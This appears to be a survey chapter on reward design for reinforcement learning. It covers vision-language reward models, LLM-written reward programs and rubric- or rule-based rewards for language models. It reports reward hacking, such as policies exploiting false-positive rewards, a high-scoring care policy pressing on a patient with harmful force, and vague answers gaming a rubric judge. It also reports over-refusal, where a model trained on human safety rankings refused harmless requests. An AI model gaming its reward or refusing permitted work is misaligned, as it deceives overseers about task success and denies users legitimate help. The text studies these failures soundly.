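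They also tested whether the discriminator had learned the goal separately from how to reach it. After training, they made red squares immovable, and success on instructions about red squares fell from 98 to 52 per cent. They then trained the policy further with the frozen discriminator as the reward, and success rose to 69.3 per cent, so the discriminator was still useful after the old behaviour had stopped working.

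### Similarity between an image and a sentence

AGILE needs goal states from the agent's own world. CLIP, a pair of encoders that map matching images and captions to nearby vectors, offers a reward without any such collection. The simplest reward is the cosine similarity between the current image and the sentence:

$$R(s) = \frac{e_L(\ell) \cdot e_I(s)}{\lVert e_L(\ell)\rVert\, \lVert e_I(s)\rVert}$$

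Here *e<sub>L</sub>*(ℓ) is the embedding of the sentence, *e<sub>I</sub>*(*s*) is the embedding of the image, and the result lies between −1 and 1. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) write in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* that Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) were the first to train robot manipulation successfully with a CLIP reward based on language. But Mahmoudieh and colleagues had to retrain the image encoder on a special dataset for the robot's task.

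Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP without further training. They trained a simulated humanoid on tasks each described in a single sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and one of them then watched 100 attempts at each task. An attempt counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. It succeeded every time at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of attempts, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible with the simulator's round feet. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP may not have distinguished them from it.

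These results depended heavily on the encoder and the graphics. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models, and the other three led to no successes. With the simulator's original colours and camera, even the largest model led to a success rate of only 36 per cent. More realistic textures raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle raised it to 100.

An image embedding also encodes the background, the lighting and everything else in the picture, which adds noise to the similarity. To remove some of it, Rocamonde and colleagues write a second, neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot". Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the neutral sentence and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let *L* be the line through **b** and **g**. The corrected reward is

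$$R_{\text{reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \big\rVert^2$$

With α = 0, the reward is the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, it depends only on the position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". Intermediate values usually work better because that direction may leave out something relevant. The correction brought the reward closer to human labels, especially for smaller CLIP models, but the humanoid learned its five poses without it.

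The neutral reference can also be an image. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version that compares two changes, using the episode's first image *s*<sub>0</sub> and an opposite instruction ℓ<sub>0</sub>, such as "close microwave" for "open microwave":

$$r(s) = \big(e_I(s) - e_I(s_0)\big) \cdot \big(e_L(\ell) - e_L(\ell_0)\big)$$

In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the similarity to the first image, weighted at 0.3, from the similarity to the goal sentence, weighted at 0.7. They took frames from six successful simulated episodes and checked whether the reward was positive for each step towards completion. It was in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 12 for a much slower method that first captions each image, but the test is too small to separate the two. In one task, the peg was about seven pixels long in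 CLIP's input, too small to show how far it had gone into its hole. The policy experiments used the score to supplement a hand-designed reward, so they don't show whether it could replace one.

### Reward models for whole videos

A single frame of a half-open drawer doesn't show whether the robot is opening or closing it. RoboCLIP therefore compares the instruction with an embedding of the whole video and gives one reward at the end, as *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes. Since 2025, researchers have mostly trained models to predict progress directly.

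Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, start from successful demonstrations. Frame *t* of a video with *T* frames gets the target *t*/*T*, and frames from a video of some other task get the target 0:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},\ell) - \tfrac{t}{T}\Big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R\big(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},\ell\big)^2$$

A network can do well on the first term by tracking its position in the video and ignoring what happens. The researchers therefore gave it position information only for the first frame. They also created examples of failure by rewinding videos. A video of a gripper closing on a cup, followed by the same frames in reverse, looks like a robot dropping the cup, and the targets for the reversed part go down.

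The reward was tested by ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 unseen tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Its rank correlation with the true order was 0.82, compared with 0.56 without rewinding and 0.47 for the best earlier method. On eight unseen tasks, policies trained with the reward reached a typical success rate of 79 per cent, about twice that of the best competitor. Training also included a bonus whenever the robot actually succeeded, which a person had to confirm in the real-robot trials. With the bonus alone, the success rate stayed near zero, so most of the success came from the progress score.

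*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a single score for the whole attempt, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The main source of data was a large collection of successful demonstrations, and the researchers turned many of these into failures by changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also created failures by cutting videos off early. People verified every example in the test set, which has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot.

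Their model with 8 billion parameters was off by 0.665 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.906, and the model they started from by 0.892. The top general-purpose models in this ranking date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Without the invented failures, the average error of the 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

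Real failures are harder to use because nobody knows how much progress a failed attempt represents. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) address this by training a model both to predict progress on successful videos and to judge which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. The model learns to rank a success above a failure at the same task, the right task above the wrong one, and normal playback above a rewound version. These comparisons let them train on more than a million trajectories, including many failures without scores.

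The test set contains 976 trajectories from three institutions, none of which were in the training data of any model compared. The models were compared using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the final rewards put failed, flawed and successful attempts in the right order and −1 if they reverse it. Robometer scored 0.64, and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's dataset, so part of its lead came from its training data.

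A comparison of Robometer's variants shows that testing only on successful videos can be misleading. The variant trained only to predict progress gave scores that rose with time in successful videos, with a correlation of 0.93, but its τ was only 0.31. Adding comparisons and failures to its training doubled τ and hardly changed the correlation. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites two newer methods, both from the summer of 2026, that use similar training signals. Dream2Reward learns from positive demonstrations, and VLM-AR3L combines absolute and relative rewards.

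All three groups also used their rewards to train real robots:

| Study | Task | Reward used in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Five tabletop tasks, average | ReWiND and human-confirmed bonus | 12% | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Human judgement | 5% | 75% |
| | | RoboReward 8B | 5% | 50% |
| | | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 5% | 10% |
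| Lee and colleagues | Open a drawer | Human judgement | 10% | 90% |
| | | RoboReward 8B | 10% | 80% |
| | | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Liang and colleagues | One-stage task | Robometer | 20% | 85% |
| | | RoboReward 4B | 20% | 55% |
| Liang and colleagues | Two-stage task | Robometer | 20% | 70% |
| | | RoboReward 4B | 20% | 20% |

Each rate in the last two studies comes from 20 attempts, so the gap between 50 and 75 per cent is five attempts. The robots and starting policies also differ between studies. Within each study, however, the more accurate reward produced the better policy. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of a reward model and the success of the policy trained on it.

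### Why false positives do more damage

A reward model can fail to reward a success, which is a false negative, or reward a failure, which is a false positive. If such errors strike at random, they are equally harmless on average. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability *p*, the model misses a fraction *m* of successes, and it rewards a fraction *f* of failures. The expected reward is

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + p\,(1-m-f)$$

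As long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, a higher success rate still earns more reward, but both errors weaken the signal equally.

Real errors depend on what is in the image, so they aren't random. Suppose the model always gives full reward when the robot holds the mug over the sink. The robot can do this 95 per cent of the time, but puts the mug down safely in only 60 per cent of its attempts. Training will then favour holding the mug there, even though the task is to put it down. If the model instead never recognises blue mugs in the sink, the robot learns nothing from blue mugs, but it isn't rewarded for a wrong behaviour either. False negatives become a serious problem when they remove so much reward that the agent has nothing left to learn from.

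Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, give a theoretical version of this argument. They treat the language score as an estimate *h*(*s*) of how much reward the agent can still collect from state *s*. Earlier theory limits how far a policy trained with such an estimate can fall short of the best one, provided the estimate is pessimistic:

$$\max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big] \Big) \ge h(s)$$

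In words, the estimate for a state must not exceed what the best next step can yield, including the estimate for the state that follows. A false positive makes the agent look closer to the goal than it is, and a single such overestimate can break the condition. False negatives don't invalidate the limit in this analysis, but the limit applies to the worst case and doesn't predict a typical run.

They then tested similarity scores for false positives by altering matching pairs of trajectory and instruction. They played the trajectory backwards, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two subtasks or left one out. The scores stayed high even though the trajectory no longer fulfilled the instruction in any of the altered pairs. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent must fetch a key and leave the room, agents received language reward even for falling off cliffs.

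To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues built an artificial reward model with perfect knowledge of the subgoals and damaged it in two ways. One version lost some of its rewarded states. The other kept them all but added false positives, giving a single reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering a share of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did. The comparison isn't entirely even because a given percentage of the map contains many more places than the same percentage of rewarded states. The researchers also acknowledge that their tasks, with very rare rewards and long sequences of steps, may exaggerate the harm.

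In AGILE, by contrast, the agent learned faster than one trained by the same algorithm with the true reward, even though the discriminator's false-positive rate was 20 to 50 per cent in the first 20 million steps. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the early false positives worked as a series of easier tasks. The false positives did little lasting harm because the discriminator, unlike a frozen reward model, kept training on the policy's latest states, so most of the wrongly rewarded states that the policy exploited soon became negative examples.

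Liang and colleagues report that in the 2026 robot experiments, the frozen model RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The program treated this score as a success and ended the attempt, so training reinforced the mistake. In the two-stage task, wrong scores also moved the robot on to the second stage too early, and its success rate stayed at 20 per cent. Average error on a five-point scale can't reveal this weakness because it counts a failure scored as 5 the same as a success scored as 1.

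### Making the reward stricter

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI, which accepts more false negatives in return for fewer false positives. They first collect similarity scores for correct pairs and set a threshold *q* that a chosen share of them, say 90 per cent, will pass. An instruction earns its reward once, when the score passes *q*, so the agent can't collect more by staying in the same place. They then subtract *p*(ℓ), the fraction of time steps at which the score for this instruction passed the threshold in the previous round:

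$$r(\tau,\ell) = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score}(\tau,\ell) \ge q] - p(\ell),\; 0\big)$$

If the score for "climb the ladder" passes on 40 per cent of steps, it is probably responding to something other than climbing, and the reward shrinks to 0.6. The next table gives results for a language reward that uses single frames, with and without an exploration bonus for new observations. Higher scores are better, and every agent also received the game's own reward.

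| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Language reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Language reward with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Language reward with BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, agents trained with the uncorrected language reward did worse than agents trained without language. BiMI fixed this in two of them, though its stricter threshold can't add information that the similarity score lacks. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, combining BiMI with the exploration bonus also worked much better than using either alone. In Minigrid, however, the combination was barely better than the exploration bonus alone, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, every version with language did worse than the agent without it.

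The video models address the problem earlier, by training on failures, and Robometer also predicts success separately from progress. In simulation, Liang and colleagues compared policies trained with different versions of their reward on two unseen tasks. The robot learned faster with the version trained on failed attempts than with the versions trained without them, and needed between a quarter and a half of the practice required with a plain success signal. Such training covers only the kinds of failure that somebody recorded or invented, while a policy keeps producing new ones as it learns. The reward can therefore rise either because the robot has learned the task or because it has found a false positive, so Rocamonde and colleagues recommend monitoring trained agents independently of the reward model.

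## Reward programs written from a text description

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward programs from a description of the task. A simulator stores the position of every object, so a short program can compute the reward from those numbers without images. A reward model that relies on camera images, by contrast, can misclassify a mug held over the sink as a mug in the sink.

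### How a sentence becomes code

The language model needs the task description and a list of what the simulator measures. Many simulators give the state as an unlabelled list of numbers, so *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) first uses a language model to work out what each number represents. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents the robot and objects as Python classes with comments. The model then writes a function that computes a reward from these variables. A test run catches errors such as undefined variables, and the model tries again with the error message. In *Text2Reward*, this reduced the error rate from 10 per cent to almost zero.

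Suppose the request is "open the drawer gently". A language model might write this:

```python
def reward(s):
    reach   = -0.5  * s.gripper_to_handle           # metres
    opening =  1.0  * s.drawer_opening              # 0 = closed, 1 = open
    force   = -0.01 * max(s.handle_force - 20, 0)   # newtons above 20
    return reach + opening + force
```

The first term rewards moving the gripper towards the handle, and the second gives more reward the further the drawer is open. The third represents "gently" as a penalty for pulling with more than 20 newtons of force.

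We can compare two attempts of 100 steps each, ignoring discounting. In both, the gripper takes 20 steps to reach the handle, during which it is on average 0.2 metres away from it, and then holds on. The first robot opens the drawer evenly over 40 steps with a force of 10 newtons. The second yanks it open in 5 steps with a force of 100 newtons.

| Part of the score | Slow pull | Yank |
|---|---|---|
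| Reach | −2 | −2 |
| Opening | 60 | 77.5 |
| Force, weight 0.01 | 0 | −4 |
| **Total with weight 0.01** | **58** | **71.5** |
| Force, weight 0.1 | 0 | −40 |
| **Total with weight 0.1** | **58** | **35.5** |

With the smaller weight, the yank scores higher because opening early earns 17.5 extra points and loses only 4. The slow pull scores higher once the weight exceeds about 0.044. The word "gently" doesn't determine the weight, so the language model has to guess it.

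*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes testing a reward function by comparing its ranking of behaviours with a person's, using a version of Kendall's τ. A person would rank the slow pull first, the yank second and a drawer left closed last. With weight 0.01, the code orders two of the three pairs of behaviours as the person would, so τ is 1/3. With weight 0.1, it orders all three pairs that way, so τ is 1.

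### From templates to free code

The first well-known system gave the language model much less freedom. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 fill in a template that described the robot's motion, such as the height of its body. A second call to GPT-4 turned this description into settings for terms that people had written in advance:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

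Each *r<sub>i</sub>* measures the gap between the robot's state and a target ψ<sub>i</sub>, for example the actual height minus the desired height, and *n<sub>i</sub>* turns the gap into a penalty. The language model chose only the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* and the targets. A planner recalculated the best next movements at every control step, without training a policy, so users saw the result at once and could ask for changes. The system reliably solved 90 per cent of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50 per cent for a language model that combined ready-made skills.

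Such a system can only reward what its prepared terms cover. When Xie and colleagues adapted it for comparison, it worked on just two tasks in one of their benchmarks, partly because its terms treated each object as a single point, which poorly represents objects such as office chairs. Text2Reward therefore had GPT-4 write the terms too, and trained policies on the resulting reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, these policies matched or beat policies trained with expert-written rewards. The method also taught two simulated robots six movements that had no expert-written reward, including a backflip, with success rates of 94 to 100 per cent, judged from videos.

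Writing free-form code also gave the model more room to misinterpret a request. When told to make a four-legged robot lie down, without being told which way its body should face, the model wrote a reward that made the robot lie upside down. A user who had seen only the video pointed this out, and the next version of the reward fixed it.

### Eureka's loop

It is hard to tell from a reward function what a policy will do with it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, therefore trained a policy on every candidate:

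1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The program trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A success measure *F* scores the trained policies, and the program keeps the reward function behind the best one.
4. The program writes a text report listing the value of *F* and of each reward term at several points in training.
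5. GPT-4 reads the winning code and the report and writes 16 new versions. The search runs for five rounds.

In the drawer example, the report might show that the force penalty stayed near −4 throughout training while the opening term rose to 77, which would suggest that the penalty was too weak to influence the policy. Without the report on individual terms, Eureka's average score on one of its two benchmarks fell by 28.6 per cent. Two rounds of 16 candidates also gave better results than a single round of 32, so rewriting helped more than extra first drafts.

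The researchers tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Its rewards did at least as well as the human-written ones on all 9 tasks in the first benchmark and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks in the second, or 83 per cent of tasks overall. The average improvement was 52 per cent on a normalised scale.

The human-written rewards were a strong baseline, because the researchers who designed the tasks wrote them and the training settings had been tuned to suit them. But Eureka ran its search five times per task, so it could choose from up to 400 candidates, while each task had only one human-written reward. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, warns that comparing only the final policies hides how much searching went into them. Some of the candidates are also near-duplicates. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*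 (2025) shows two from the same round that differ in little more than whether a term is named "forward_velocity_reward" or "velocity_reward".

The loop also depends on somebody already having a way to measure success. Formally, it looks for

$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

where 𝒜<sub>M</sub>(*R*) is the policy that training produces in simulator *M* with reward *R*. The benchmarks supplied *F*, which on the two-handed tasks was a programmed check for success. Eureka thus solves the problem of sparse reward, by finding a function that is easier to learn from than *F*, but it leaves open the question of what counts as success. If *F* only checks whether the drawer is open, the search has no reason to prefer the slow pull.

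Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the success measure *F* may not match what people want, or may not exist, so in one experiment a person watched a simulated humanoid run and wrote the feedback instead. The resulting policy ran a little more slowly than the one Eureka had optimised for *F*, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it.

### Checking a reward before training on it

Training a policy on each of 80 candidates per search is expensive. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, reduced this cost with a method called CARD, which appeared in a journal in 2025. CARD writes one reward function at a time. It trains a policy on the first version and saves successful and failed trajectories. When the language model revises the code, CARD recalculates the reward of these saved trajectories and checks whether the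 successes still score higher. Ideally,

$$\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^{+}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^{-}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$$

where 𝒯<sup>+</sup> contains the successes and 𝒯<sup>−</sup> the failures. Dividing by the length |τ| matters because a successful attempt usually ends early, while a failed one can go on collecting small rewards. In practice, CARD accepts a revision if about 80 per cent of the comparisons come out right. Otherwise it skips the training and tells the language model which trajectories the code ranked wrongly.

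On 10 of 12 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained with CARD's rewards matched or outperformed those trained with expert-written rewards. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (word fragments that the language model reads or writes) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. Two revisions were usually enough, and a third made the policy considerably worse on two tasks.

CARD's check can reject a reward that scores failure higher than success, but it can't detect a reward that encourages success by the wrong means. Yanking a drawer open still counts as a success, so the code with the weak force penalty passes the check.

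### Requests about the order of subtasks

Some requests depend on what the robot did earlier. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that carries apples and eggs to a sink and should alternate between them. An ordinary reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) depends only on the current state and action, so it can't reward alternation unless the state records what the robot delivered last.

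Their method, L2HR, has the language model write two reward functions for an agent that first chooses a subtask and then carries it out:

$$\tilde r_H(o^-, s, o) \qquad\qquad \tilde r_L(s, o, a)$$

Here *o* is the current subtask, such as fetching an egg, and *o*<sup>−</sup> is the previous one. The high-level reward *r̃<sub>H</sub>* can therefore favour fetching an egg after an apple. The low-level reward *r̃<sub>L</sub>* can penalise passing close to a stool only while the robot is handling eggs. Both are added to the existing rewards for completing the task and its subtasks.

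GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards for each setting. The next table includes only the rewards with which the agent still completed the task, and shows how many of those led it to comply fully with the request.

| Environment | Request | One reward function | Two reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver one type of supply before starting the next, and avoid danger zones while carrying | 12.5% | 69.2% |
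| iTHOR | Alternate apples and eggs, and avoid the stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10% | 92.9% |

The percentages are based on few candidates, but the gaps are large. Thirty people who watched videos from two of the environments reached the same conclusion, rating compliance with the chopping order on a five-point scale at 4.47 for two reward functions and 1.70 for one.

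A programmer could handle the first two cases by adding the last delivery to the state. The kitchen result is more informative because a single function could have expressed the chopping order there. That function would need to infer from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, and only one candidate did this. With named subtasks, the language model could refer to "chop onion" directly.

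### How often the result matches the intent

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why first drafts of reward programs go wrong. It uses small grid worlds where an agent must, for instance, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One program gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5 per cent of attempts. Other programs used the wrong numbers to stand for actions or used variables that didn't exist.

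The researchers then had the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, revise its code after short training runs, with different amounts of feedback.

| Reward used in training | Success in DoorKey | Success in KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| First draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised with success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
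| The same, plus a diagnosis of the current draft | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |

Telling the model the score did little on its own, while giving it the list of common mistakes helped a lot. The extra gain from the diagnosis could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues put the same list and a complete description of the variables into the first prompt, revision no longer reliably helped any of three models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5. A generated reward can also be worse than none. In another grid world, where the agent must avoid lava, the first drafts lowered success from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent.

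These tests measure success against a clear goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, also examines whether high-scoring policies behave as people would want. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for six published methods on up to 21 robot tasks. Every method trained 40 policies per search except CARD, which used about a tenth of the simulated practice and did somewhat worse. REvolve, which evolves several groups of candidates side by side, had the best scores overall. The others were hard to tell apart.

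Two of the researchers then watched videos of the policies and rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. On Meta-World's tabletop tasks, their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark score (0.78). The correlation was only 0.36 on Assistax, which simulates care for patients, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, which includes walking and crawling. Nine of the 67 trained humanoid policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also programmed one humanoid to hop backwards and another to rock on the spot, and both earned similar rewards. On Assistax, one high-scoring policy for scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

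There were only two raters, but the force doesn't depend on their opinion. The force also shows a weakness in the success measure that searching for higher scores can't fix. One alternative is to judge the behaviour, as in *RDA* (2026), which replaces Eureka's report on reward terms with an analysis of images from the trained policy's attempts and selects candidates without the benchmark score. In the comparison, its results were less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, where success depends on forces and speeds that are hard to see.

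In medicine, policies can rarely be tested by trial and error. *medR* (2026) reports that reward code written directly by language models was consistently suboptimal for learning treatment policies from patient records. For sepsis, GPT-5's code led to a high score for survival (0.73) but a lower score for competence (0.50), which the researchers interpret as a sign of inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

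### What code can and cannot express

A person can read a reward program before anyone trains on it, which isn't possible with the weights of a neural reward model. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a program that ranked first in a search for rewards to train language models. It gives the full 3 points to any response whose reasoning has at least three non-empty lines. A reader can see within seconds that the program never uses the correct answer. The mistake in the walking-in-circles reward is just as easy to see, and changing one number fixes the drawer example. But reading can miss problems, because the effect of a reward term's weight depends on what the policy learns to do, and a program can look sensible even when it has the direction of an axis wrong.

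A reward program can use only what the simulator measures or what it can calculate from those measurements. If the simulator doesn't provide the force on the handle, the language model can penalise the drawer's speed instead, which is a different reading of "gently". No reward program can penalise breaking the glasses inside the drawer if the simulator doesn't include them. In the apples-and-eggs task, the single reward functions often referred to a nonexistent variable for the last delivery, or used the robot's position to guess the item.

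Real robots have far fewer exact measurements than simulated ones. When Xie and colleagues moved their trained policies to a real arm, they estimated the positions of the cubes with a depth camera and an image segmentation model. A reward program running on the real arm would need the same estimates, so errors in perception would affect the reward too.

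## Written criteria as rewards for language models

A reward program needs numbers from a simulator, and no simulator records whether an answer is helpful. When the agent is a language model, the reward has to come from a judgement about text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the rest of the framework carries over easily. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The model usually receives one reward, when the answer is complete.

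### Criteria that only the labellers read

In 2022 the usual way to get such a reward was to train a model on people's comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The prompt is an instruction, such as "Write a story about a wise frog", and both the policy and the reward model take it as input.

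1. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs for training the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters.
3. The model from step 1 then answered 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the score

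$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *r* is the reward model's score. The second term penalises answers that are much more probable under the new policy π than under π<sub>SFT</sub>, the model from step 1. This limits how far training can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

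The roughly 40 contractors who labelled the data had written criteria in their guidelines, but the reward model learned only from their rankings. Two labellers agreed on which of two outputs was better about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first when ranking training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They would have needed new rankings to train the reward model on the evaluation priorities.

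### Principles in place of labellers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave the criteria to a model instead. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. One is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Such a principle is a reward description, like "a chipped mug is worse than a slow job".

In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers. In the second, it produced two answers to each of 182,831 provocative prompts. A feedback model received each pair as a multiple-choice question with a randomly chosen principle. Its probabilities for the two options, scaled to sum to one, became the label, so 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B gave a label of 75 per cent for A. These labels, mixed with human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model, and the rest of the process was the same as for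 InstructGPT.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, whereas the older labels had rewarded evasion.

With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, the probabilities it gave as labels were close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 40 and 60 per cent made the assistant's answers less extreme.

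### Rules split into yes-or-no statements

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the feedback model to decide what counts as harmful. OpenAI wanted to specify exactly which requests to refuse and in what style. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, therefore split its policy into short statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user's request". A grader model estimates the probability φ<sub>i</sub> that each statement is true, and the total reward is

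$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

where *R*<sub>rm</sub> comes from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. The rules also combine statements into classes, which depend on the request. A refusal is ideal for a request to build a bomb and bad for "How can I kill a Python process?", a harmless programming question.

The weights *w<sub>i</sub>* are fitted to synthetic answers already ranked according to the rules. For each pair of a better answer *a* and a worse answer *b*, the fitting procedure minimises max(0, 1 + *R*<sub>tot</sub>(*b*) − *R*<sub>tot</sub>(*a*)), which is zero when the total reward for *a* exceeds that for *b* by at least 1. Researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's prompts.

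| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. Team members made these judgements without knowing which model had written each answer.

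The human rankings led to so many refusals because too few of them placed a refusal last. In a first run, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, even though the annotators' guidelines covered such requests. The rule-based reward avoids the ranking step by applying the rules during training, but it needs a capable grader. As graders, the smallest model judged the statements correctly 44 per cent of the time and the largest 94 per cent.

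### A rubric for every prompt

Good refusals resemble each other, so a fixed set of rules can describe them. What makes a good answer to a medical question depends on the question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge model then decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it (*c<sub>j</sub>* = 1) or not (*c<sub>j</sub>* = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

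$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a user writes "I spilled hot tea on my arm. What should I do?", and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B, as marked by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains that a large burn, or one with white or charred skin, needs a doctor | 3 | 0 | 1 |
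| Uses plain language | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **1.0** |

Answer A meets the first and third criteria and scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Answer B adds the sentence "Do get help if you need it." This doesn't tell the user which burns need a doctor, but if the judge accepts it, Answer B scores 1.0.

Most rubric training uses an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

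$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* more probable and the others less probable. In a group with three copies of answer A and one of answer B, B gets +1.73 and each A gets −0.58. This moves the model strongly towards the vague sentence, even though all four answers are equally useful to somebody with a burnt arm.
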